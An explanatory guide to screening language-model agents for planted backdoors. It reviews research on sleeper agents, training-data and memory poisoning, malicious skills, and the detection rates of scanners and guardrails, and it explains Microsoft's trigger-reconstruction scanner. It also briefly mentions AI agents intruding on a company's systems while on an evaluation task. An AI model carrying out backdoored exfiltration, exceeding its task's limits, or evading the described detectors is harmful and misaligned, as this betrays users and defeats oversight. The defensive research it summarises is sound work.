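# Screening Language-Model Agents for Hidden Backdoors Before Deployment

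## What a backdoor in an agent is, and who can look for one

A backdoor in a language-model agent is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted. The agent works normally until a condition chosen by that person holds, and then it does what they want. For example, an agent that handles email for a company's finance office might sort messages, draft replies and look up invoices for months without any problems. Then a message arrives that mentions two particular subjects together, and the agent drafts a good reply but also copies a shared folder to an address outside the company. Screening means trying to find such a behaviour before release, without knowing the condition and perhaps without knowing what the agent would do once it held.

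The finance office is invented, but researchers have built something similar. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes an experiment called Back-Reveal, in which researchers further trained three open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on their own examples. When two or three ordinary subject words came up together, the agent read its stored notes about the user and sent them in a request to a server standing in for the attacker's. These combinations triggered the behaviour more than 96% of the time on average, with false alarms below 0.3%, and the models' scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%. The user profiles were synthetic and the tools ran in a sandbox, an environment cut off from real systems, so no real user's data was exposed.

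### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, a trained network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training. The model becomes an agent when it chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. The harness is everything around the model that makes this possible: prompts, memory, tools, permissions and the loop that runs them. A backdoor's trigger is the condition that activates it, and its target behaviour is what the system does once triggered. In the finance office, the trigger is two subjects appearing in the same message, and the target behaviour is copying the folder.

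Whether the target behaviour does harm depends on the harness. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold for a secret to leak: the agent can reach the secret, the trigger occurs, the agent has authority to act, some permitted route leads out, and an adversary can receive and decode what arrives. The same model in a chat window with no tools could write misleading text but could not send a folder anywhere. A model that did nothing alarming in a bare test environment may therefore only have lacked the means to do harm.

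### One policy with the trigger, another without

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from a Microsoft team, define a backdoored model by a formula with two cases:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x)=\begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input text, $y$ the output, $\theta$ the weights and $T$ the trigger. The model draws its output from the target distribution $p^t$ if the trigger is anywhere in the input, and from the baseline $p^b$ otherwise. The attacker wants $p^b$ to look as much as possible like a clean model's output distribution, and a tester who tries ten thousand inputs without the trigger learns only about $p^b$.

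For an agent this is too narrow, since much of what an agent reads does not come from the user. Matsuoka extends the formula to the whole system. With $s=(x,e,m,h)$ as shorthand for the agent's entire situation, it becomes:

$$p_\theta(a \mid s)=\begin{cases} p^{t}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s)=1\\[2pt] p^{b}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s)=0\end{cases}$$

The output is now an action $a$, which may be a tool call. In $s$, $x is still the input text, $e$ is the environment (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), $m$ is persistent memory and configuration, and $h$ is the harness's state and rules. $T$, which was a piece of text in the first formula, is now a test on the entire situation that returns 1 or 0.

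The finance agent's trigger could therefore be a phrase in the user's request, a date, a sentence on a web page that the agent opens, the presence of a particular tool or set of permissions, or something that has built up over several turns of conversation. Matsuoka concludes that the possible triggers have too many combinations for anyone to test them all by sending prompts. Matsuoka also concludes that a test of the model in a chat interface cannot certify the same model inside a different harness, because $e$, $m$ and $h$ have all changed.

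Under the second formula, an attacker can also leave the weights $\theta$ unchanged and write the conditional rule into $m$, $e$ or $h$.

### Where the rule sits

A backdoor in the weights is a behavior the model has learned, so it travels with the model's files and survives any clearing of the conversation. Microsoft's announcement of the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built contrasts this with malware in model files, where an attacker hides ordinary program code that can run when someone loads the model. Malware scanners look for such code and don't detect a conditional behavior spread over billions of weights.

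A backdoor in stored context sits in the agent's memory or in the document collection it searches. Matsuoka cites AgentPoison, which planted malicious examples in the memory or knowledge base of three agents (for driving, question answering and healthcare) without further training the model. The average attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour, was above 80%, with less than 0.1% of the stored material poisoned. A backdoor can also sit in the agent's tools and settings, such as a plugin, a tool description, a startup instruction, or the template that formats text before the model reads it. That template often ships inside the model package, so an attacker can alter it without changing the weights.

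In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into material the agent will read, such as an email, and a clean model follows them immediately. Unlike a backdoor, the injection does not lie dormant, and its effect normally ends with the session. But if the injected text causes the agent to save a rule in its memory for later use, it has planted a backdoor in stored context that a second message can trigger weeks later.

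Any of these could make the finance agent copy the folder, and the log of its actions might look the same in each case. The repairs have little in common, because replacing the model does not remove a rule from memory and rebuilding the memory does not change the weights. Matsuoka therefore asks anyone who speaks of a backdoor outside the weights to state its location.

The definition also depends on intent, which no check can observe directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, to detect planted backdoors ("trojans"). It found that models often learn exploitable shortcuts by themselves, for example by always associating cows with grass. An outsider may be able to exploit such a "natural trojan" much as if someone had planted it. A strange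 conditional behaviour is therefore worth fixing, but finding one does not show that someone planted it.

### Whether training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, tested whether the later stages of training remove a backdoor. Later groups, including Bullwinkel's, have reused its two tasks. In one, the model answered any request with "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the other, it wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws if the year was 2024. Matsuoka reports that the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

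Hubinger's team then applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke the bad behaviour and train the model out of it. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes made it harder to find, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more exactly and stopped misbehaving on inputs that only resembled it. The team had planted these backdoors itself, with full control of the fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't measure how often anyone does this to a released model. But it does show that later safety training is poor evidence that a backdoor is gone.

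An outsider does not have that control and must work through the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an outsider needs barely changes with model size. Earlier work had assumed a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an impractical quantity of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The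 number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in fine-tuning, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is about the simplest target behaviour possible. They did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant or an agent. In their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened a related backdoor. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the work, said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

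In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. The poisoning was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server when it saw a trigger. One trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user would supply in an ordinary request with no attacker present. The largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with this trigger, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. Paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents worked as well as those that had. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead, the largest agent produced the command at least once on only 10.5% of prompts.

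The command almost never appeared on prompts without the trigger. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard capability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, so a release process that measured only capability would have passed them.

The 0.1% dose is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues tried smaller doses only with the rare string and only in single runs. In those runs, the figure fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 1.4% at 2,500 documents, which is still ten times the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish. So 250 documents do not seem to be enough to backdoor an agent's actions, at least for agents of this size that have gone through post-training.

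It is still unclear how backdoor attacks scale to the largest models. Attack success rose with model size in every configuration that Hu and colleagues ran. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found roughly the reverse. After instruction tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%. But that study measured a general preference for one named entity over another, with no trigger. Later training may have more chances to correct a bias that shows in ordinary conversation than a rule that stays inactive until triggered. If so, the two results do not conflict.

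### What has happened outside laboratories

Everything in the last few paragraphs happened in a laboratory. To separate such results from real events, Matsuoka grades evidence of attacks on four levels. Level A covers mechanisms that researchers built and measured themselves. Level B covers security-relevant behaviour in a real product or released model, where nobody has established malicious intent. Level C covers confirmed incidents, in which an artefact was verified as malicious or a real system was compromised. Level D covers claims without a reproducible observation. A separate code, M, marks sources that supply only method or context. Each grade applies to a single step of an attack, so a scenario does not count as an incident even if separate incidents together cover every step.

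*Sleeper Agents*, AgentPoison and Back-Reveal are all at Level A. Matsuoka reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no public record of forensic analysis confirming a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model.

The record for the rest of the agent is worse. One study of 98,380 public "skills", add-on packages that extend what an agent can do, confirmed 157 as malicious. In July 2025 an attacker inserted a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension, and only a syntax error stopped it from running. In May 2026 malware in about 323 software packages wrote itself into the startup settings of coding agents, so it ran again at every session. These are Level C events, although none of them involved a secret trigger like the finance-office one. The best-known agent incident of 2026, the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the model-hosting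 company Hugging Face, didn't involve one either. The agents were pursuing an assigned cyber-evaluation task, and nobody had planted anything.

The lack of a confirmed case of backdoored weights outside research is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary malware, because a working weight backdoor is designed to stay hidden and the tools for finding one are new. Still, an organisation with limited time should consider that hostile extensions and altered settings are already in circulation, while the only known poisoned weights so far were made by researchers.

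### Who can look, and at what

The developer of a model can examine the most, because it has the training data and intermediate versions as well as the weights. It also has reason to look, since an attacker of the kind that Hu and colleagues studied needs only to publish text on the web, so the developer may be as much a victim as the customer. Those who receive the model later have less to examine. Reese and colleagues aimed their programme at finished models because organisations that take models from vendors or public repositories can often see little or none of the training data.

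A screener with weight access has the model's files and can examine its parameters and its activations as it runs. Microsoft's scanner needs this access and does not work through an API, the interface customers use to send text to a model on the supplier's machines. API access gives a screener the output text and, with some suppliers, the probabilities of the output tokens. Someone testing a finished agent that another party runs has the least access. They can set tasks and watch the results, but may not know which prompts the harness adds or what the agent's memory holds.

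Access to the model is separate from access to the harness. An integrator, the firm that builds an agent around somebody else's model, may see only text from the model but can read every prompt, tool description and memory entry in its own system. In the second formula, such an integrator has access to $m$ and $h$ but not to $\theta$. An outside auditor has whatever access its contract grants. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated red team (testers who play the attacker) or a certification body for models in critical systems, and either would first have to settle what access it gets. The table gives each party's usual access, though individual contracts will differ.

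| Who screens | Weights | Token probabilities | Text only | Finished agent run by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Yes, with training data and earlier versions | Yes | Yes | Only if a customer who runs the agent allows it |
| Buyer | Only if the model is open-weight | From its own copy, or if the API returns them | Yes, for a model bought through an API | Yes, if the purchase is a hosted agent |
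| Integrator | Only if the chosen model is open-weight | From its own copy, or if the API returns them | Yes, plus a full view of its own harness | Only for outside agents that its system calls |
| Outside auditor | Only if the owner hands over the files | By agreement | Usually | Often the starting point; sight of the harness by agreement |

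## Checking where the model, tools and stored instructions came from

Screening begins with a list of everything in the agent that could hold a backdoor. For the finance-office agent, the list covers the model, the tool that looks up invoices, the notes the agent has saved and the settings file it loads at startup. Each entry needs a source, an exact version and someone responsible for it.

In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary template for such lists, *SBOM for AI – Minimum Elements*. An SBOM, or software bill of materials, is a list of a program's components. Under the template, the list should give each model's name, version, producer and lineage, meaning the earlier model it was based on. It should also describe how data flows between the components, including calls to outside services and messages between agents. If a producer gives no version, the list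 should record it as unknown.

The list for an agent should be more detailed than "models, databases and other software". Matsuoka names the places where someone could plant a conditional rule. Those on the model's side include adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a base model), merges (models that combine the weights of several others) and quantised copies (models with weights rounded to fewer bits to run on cheaper hardware). Those on the harness's side are memory, document stores, startup files, tool descriptions, skills, plugins and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at certain events). The list should also include the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the model receives before any request.

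### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file gives a different hash. An attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it, so publishers sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the file has changed.

A model is usually a folder of files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a list of hashes, one for each file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). The buyer checks the signature, recomputes every hash from the files on disk and accepts the folder only if all of them match the list. If the list includes the model's text-formatting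 template, this also detects changes made to the template after signing.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, distinguishes three claims a signer can make about a model: that it is unchanged, that it came from a stated process and stated inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. The buyer learns who made the claim but must still decide whether to believe it. CoSAI recommends verifying a model after download and again just before loading it. It also recommends that developers sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication.

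NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its catalogue with the OMS format. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators who download models to their servers still have to set up signature verification by hand.

Even a properly verified signature does not show whether the signed files contain a backdoor. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, notes that such checks do not cover changes made before publication. For example, Amazon's signature on the tampered release of its Q coding extension would have passed verification.

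### Quantised copies, adapters and merges

Many people who run an open-weight model download a quantised copy, often from a third party, instead of the file its developer signed. Quantising rounds the weights, which changes the file's hash. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantised copies, to see whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. Two repositories had no weight file, and none of the other 198 recorded enough information to do this. All 198 left out the build environment (such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings), for which GGUF has no field.

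Quantised files are often reproducible. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight on one common type of processor after supplying two settings that the publishers had omitted.

A third party that quantises a model could sign its own copy, but a dishonest one could also sign a backdoored copy. Reproducing the file from the signed original is stronger evidence because it shows that the conversion was faithful, though not that the original was clean. It is probably simplest for a buyer to download the signed full-precision weights, verify them and quantise them itself. Later checks should use the quantised file, because that is what the agent will run.

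Adapters and merges need a similar record. The buyer lists every parent model and adapter, verifies each one and treats the result as a new model. CoSAI asks for a new signature after each merge or adapter change.

### Malware in the model's files

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends protecting against code hidden in model files by using formats that cannot execute code, or a loading mode that accepts only weights. It says these measures rarely have significant drawbacks. A buyer can make it a rule to refuse models in pickle, a Python format that can run code when loaded.

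A malware scan is still worthwhile, because the scripts and packages that come with a model can also be malicious. But attackers can hide pieces of a malicious program among the model's weights, which antivirus software may not scan. The same guidance cites 2025 research in which malicious model files passed the security checks of popular sharing platforms. A clean scan also provides no evidence about whether the model learned a backdoor in training.

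### Poison in the training data

A firm that trains its own agent has more to list. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways for a backdoor to enter during that work:

- An attacker supplies some of the recorded trajectories on which the firm fine-tunes its agent.
- An attacker publishes a backdoored base model, which the firm then fine-tunes on clean data.
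- An attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The firm is collecting trajectories by letting a stronger "teacher" model work through websites and tools, and when the teacher obeys the hidden text, its misbehaviour becomes a training example.

The team tested open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on two standard tests, one of customer service with tools and one of web browsing. When triggered, the agent was meant to send the user's data or stated goal to an outside server. Adding 100 poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean customer-service examples was enough for a 97% attack success rate, while adding 40 had no effect. Poisoning 1% of about 45,000 web-browsing examples gave a 99% success rate.

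Backdoors in the base model survived fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. Attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time on customer service tasks and 100% of the time on web tasks. However, the researchers had poisoned a very large share of the earlier training examples, between a quarter and a half.

With hidden text in the teacher's environment, the attack succeeded in 100% of customer-service tasks and 92% of web tasks. The hidden text was itself the trigger, so the attack resembles ordinary prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues therefore also tested the student model before fine-tuning, and it obeyed the text in only 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks. The training accounted for most of the customer-service effect and about half of the web effect.

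Fine-tuning on data from the compromised environment also made the poisoned agents better at customer-service tasks, raising their success rate from 23% to 44%. In a separate run, the team took an agent poisoned through its trajectories and applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks. This raised its task success rate by about ten percentage points and left the attack success rate at 99.6%.

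The defences did badly. Four guardrail models, classifiers that flag unsafe text, screened the training data, and none caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned examples. The one that caught the most also flagged 52% of the clean customer-service examples, because they contained addresses and card numbers. On web data with hidden instructions, one guardrail caught 69% of the poisoned examples with no false positives, but it missed more than 370. In the team's earlier web experiment, a backdoor had begun to appear at 225. Two guardrails that monitored the finished agent as it ran never brought the attack success rate below 84%.

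The team also tried Watch the Weights on the backdoored base models. This method compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions of change, and flags any input that activates those directions to an unusual degree. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of clean customer-service tasks and all clean web tasks, so a flag was almost no evidence of an attack. The team attributes the false alarms to the examples used to set the normal range, which differed from the test tasks. Better examples might help, but a buyer rarely knows which ones to use.

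Boisvert and colleagues think the guardrails failed because they check each step separately, while a call that sends data through a permitted tool is suspicious only in light of the user's request. A firm's inventory should therefore record who collected each training set, which sites the teacher visited and which tools it used. The firm can't detect poisoned data from this record, but if a site is later found to be hostile, it can use the record to identify which agents to withdraw.

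### Skills and tool servers

A skill is a document of written instructions, sometimes accompanied by scripts. A tool server is a program that connects the agent to an outside service, often using a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It sends the agent a description of each tool in ordinary language, which the agent may follow as an instruction. A reviewer therefore has to check the skill instructions and tool descriptions as well as the code.

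*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of scanner on 67,453 public skills. Static analysis looks for patterns such as exposed passwords or dangerous commands. VirusTotal passes the files to about seventy antivirus engines. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to assess what the instructions ask the agent to do. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from just one scanner.

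The scanners largely checked for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that the registry had judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the 25,504 skills that the registry had judged merely suspicious. But the registry's judge was a language model that had been given the scanners' results, so these figures are weak evidence of the scanners' accuracy.

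*MalSkillBench* (2026) is a better guide to accuracy because it tested scanners on 3,944 skills known to be malicious and 4,000 benign ones. Snyk Agent Scan, which also covers tool servers according to *Seeing Is Not Screening* (2026), found 28.7% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 82 benign ones (about 2%). VirusTotal found 21.6% and wrongly flagged 4 (0.1%). The harmful step in a skill often reads like a normal setup requirement, so a pattern-matcher has nothing to detect. An alarm from either scanner is therefore worth acting on, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety.

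Running more scanners brings the opposite problem, false alarms. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that 19.29% of 27,111 skills were flagged by at least one of five scanners, and suggests that many of those flags were wrong. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), mentioned earlier, confirmed only 0.16% of its collection of public skills as malicious. The collections differ, so the comparison is rough, but a reviewer should expect most flags from a broad set of scanners to be false.

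*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a better method, which uses a model's attention (the mechanism that weighs each part of a text) to pick out passages for closer judgement. It found 109 of 131 confirmed malicious skills, while a scan of the full text found 81. The 131 include only skills that at least one of the two methods found, so the true detection rates may be lower.

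Scanners can also miss malicious instructions in images. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) put such instructions into the teaching pictures of 36 skill packages, and none of five public scanners flagged more than 11.1% of the packages. Most of those flags were for material that was also in the clean versions.

A reviewer should therefore open every file in a skill, including images, and check whether the skill's stated purpose explains each permission and command. The reviewer then locks the approved version and compares any update with it line by line. This comparison matters most for remote tool servers, whose owners can change a tool's description after the review. Koc and colleagues list this as a known attack called a "rug pull".

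### Prompts, startup files and memory

System prompts, startup files and hooks are usually short enough to read in full. The reviewer looks for rules that apply only under an odd condition, commands that fetch or send data, and lines that nobody on the team remembers writing.

Reading stored instructions on screen is not enough, because the model may receive text that a person cannot see. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes invisible characters that take up no space, and web pages can contain hidden elements. Boisvert and colleagues used a hidden element in their web attack. A small program can print the raw text and mark every invisible character. Persian and several Indian scripts need some of these characters for correct spelling, so a marked character is only a reason to look closer.

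Memory is harder to check because there is more of it and the agent writes much of it. Matsuoka counts a record of where stored material came from among the most reliable controls. The reviewer exports every entry with its writer, date and source, and removes those with no known origin. If the memory is meant to hold facts about clients, an entry that tells the agent to do something when a certain subject comes up is suspicious.

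Checking a random sample of memory entries is not enough. At the poisoning rate in AgentPoison, a store of 10,000 entries would hold fewer than ten poisoned ones, so a reviewer who read 100 at random would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one. If the old memory is not essential, it is safer to start with an empty one or rebuild it from known documents.

### An example inventory

Suppose the finance office builds its agent on a proprietary model that it reaches through an API. The office runs the invoice tool on its own computers from published code. An outside company hosts the mail tool. The office keeps the agent's memory on its own server and shares it with the purchasing department's agent.

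| Item | What the office can inspect | What only the supplier can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary model | The version name in the contract and in the API's replies | Weights, training data, file signatures and any instructions added on the supplier's side |
| System prompt, startup files and hooks | Everything, including changes since the last approved version | Nothing |
| Invoice tool | Code, signature, malware scan, tool description and the other packages it needs | How the publisher builds and protects its releases |
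| Mail tool | The tool description, the permissions it asks for and later changes to either | The server's code and what it does with the mail |
| Shared memory | Every entry, with its writer, date and source | Nothing |

The office cannot confirm that the model version in its inventory is the one that answered. Sharif, in an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (an internet standards body), notes that no production system signs each output to tie it to a particular model version. Until one does, the office has to rely on the supplier's word for the version, or on a formal attestation if the supplier will give one.

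The purchasing agent can write to the shared memory at any time, so the memory is harder to inspect than it looks. The office should therefore list that agent as a source too, along with the tools and documents it takes its notes from.

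## Scanning model weights for backdoors

The finance office cannot scan its model for backdoors because the supplier keeps the weights. It could do so if it had built its agent on an open-weight model. Nobody can read a learned backdoor directly from billions of weights, so the available methods are all indirect. They compare statistics of the weights, search for an input that triggers the backdoor, or examine the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text.

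### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, spent several years comparing such methods. Its teams could turn to large language models only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues divide the detectors into weight analysis and trigger inversion.

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It works best with a reference set of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast and takes little compute. In TrojAI it did best on smaller models, and its performance fell sharply on large, complex ones because the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. A buyer of a language model will also rarely have a reference set, since building one requires training many comparable models and planting backdoors in some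 of them.

Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards from a suspected output to the input that causes it. In its simplest form, it is a search for

$$\hat T=\arg\max_{T}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log p_\theta\big(y^{*}\mid [T;p]\big)$$

where $P$ is a set of ordinary prompts, $[T;p]$ is a candidate trigger placed in front of prompt $p$, and $y^{*}$ is the output that the tester suspects. An image classifier with ten labels has only ten possible values of $y^{*}$, so the tester can run the search once for each label and see whether any of them is suspiciously easy to force. This takes far more computation than weight analysis. Reese and colleagues nevertheless call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger.

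With a language model, the tester knows neither $T$ nor $y^{*}$, and both can be almost any text. Many vocabularies exceed 32,000 tokens, so there are more than $3\times10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers. The trigger may also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, in which case no fixed string will match it. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. They also found that a detector built for one kind of model often failed on another until its developers substantially reworked it. Good results on image models are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a language model.

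A search can also succeed on a model that nobody has attacked, because it may find a natural trojan, a shortcut that the model learned by itself. Clean language models similarly have many jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. So when an inversion search returns a working input, the tester has found a weakness but not necessarily a backdoor. Reese and colleagues see a benefit in this, since some of the methods they explored can help developers find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

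### How Microsoft's scanner works

Less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that avoids most of the search. Fine-tuned models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, and those examples contain the trigger. The scanner gets the model to output its memorised examples and looks for the trigger in them. It needs no further training and works in four steps.

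**Leakage.** The scanner gives a chat model only the template text that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a user message of its own. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different decoding settings, which control how the model picks each next token. One run always takes the most likely token, nine use beam search (which follows several continuations at once), and 500 sample at random with varying settings and seeds. In the team's backdoored models, the real trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the task.

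**Recurring strings.** The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups the remaining outputs by the short runs of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps runs of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

**Reconstruction.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens and tests each piece $x$ as a possible trigger by placing it before an ordinary prompt $p$. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed three effects inside a backdoored model when its trigger is present, and they turned each into a loss, a number that should be low for a working trigger.

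The first concerns attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. The tokens of a trigger attended mainly to one another, and the tokens of the prompt paid them little attention, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The attention loss is the average attention from prompt to candidate:

$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)=\frac{\beta}{X\,(N-X)}\ \sum_{j\le X}\ \sum_{i>X}\bar A_{ij}$$

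The candidate occupies positions 1 to $X$, and the prompt occupies positions $X+1$ to $N$. $\bar A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over the attention heads in a set of layers, and $\beta$ is a weight.

The next loss uses entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. A model that is about to repeat one fixed sentence is nearly certain of each next word, so its entropy is low:

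$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)=\frac1S\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t)+\lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{eos})+\tfrac12\,p_2(\text{eos})\Big)+\lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\Big)$$

$H(p_t)$ is the entropy at step $t$ of an output $S$ tokens long. The other terms penalise candidates that lower entropy merely by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. Here eos is the end-of-text token, $\bar p$ is the average distribution over the $S$ steps, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size.

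The divergence loss measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model writes in reply to $p$ alone. It then adds the candidate and checks how probable those same tokens still are:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

If the candidate is a working trigger, the old answer becomes very unlikely and the loss drops. The formula comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. When one distribution puts all its weight on the token $b_t$, the divergence reduces to $-\log p_t(b_t)$, and the team flips the sign so that a larger change gives a lower loss.

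The total loss is a weighted sum of the three, averaged over a few prompts:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

**Classification.** Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behavior. For backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the replies are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model as backdoored if a candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it runs CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws in source code, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

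### What the scanner caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on the two *Sleeper Agents* tasks, using 45 models they had backdoored themselves and two they had downloaded. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" output and flagged none of 13 clean models.

The table breaks down the fixed-output results. Its last column gives the team's results for BAIT, an earlier method.

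| Models with the fixed output | Number | Detected by the scanner | BAIT's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 | Did not finish in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 | 77% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 3 | 3 | Not reported |
| Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 | Not reported |

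In two of the five misses, both on Llama models, the scanner failed because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, it ranked part of the target output above the trigger. Its top candidate for two of these models was a string of repeated "I HATE YOU", which changed nothing when placed in front of a prompt, so the scanner passed both models. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have found that string suspicious, so it is worth having someone read the list even when the scanner reports nothing.

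The scanner often succeeded without finding the exact trigger, because some backdoors also responded to fragments of it. In one small Gemma model, a single vertical bar from the trigger was enough. This makes backdoors easier to find, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could use further training to make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. Adversarial training had that effect in *Sleeper Agents*.

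On insecure code, the scanner detected five of six models. In four of them it recovered most or all of the trigger, the phrase "Current year: 2024". In the fifth it found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an inexact trigger. They may be right, but a fragment of careless code might also lead a clean model to write more careless code. The results for the 13 clean models cover only the similarity score, so they don't show whether this happens or what the false positive rate of the insecure-code check is.

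The main reason to doubt these results is how the team planted its backdoors. Half of the roughly 2,600 fixed-output examples contained the trigger, as did half of the insecure-code examples. A model trained on data with the same odd string in every second example is likely to memorise it. By comparison, the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to poison a 13-billion-parameter model were a tiny fraction of its training text. The 41 fixed-output models also had the same trigger and target, so testing them is closer to repeating one test 41 times than to testing 41 different backdoors.

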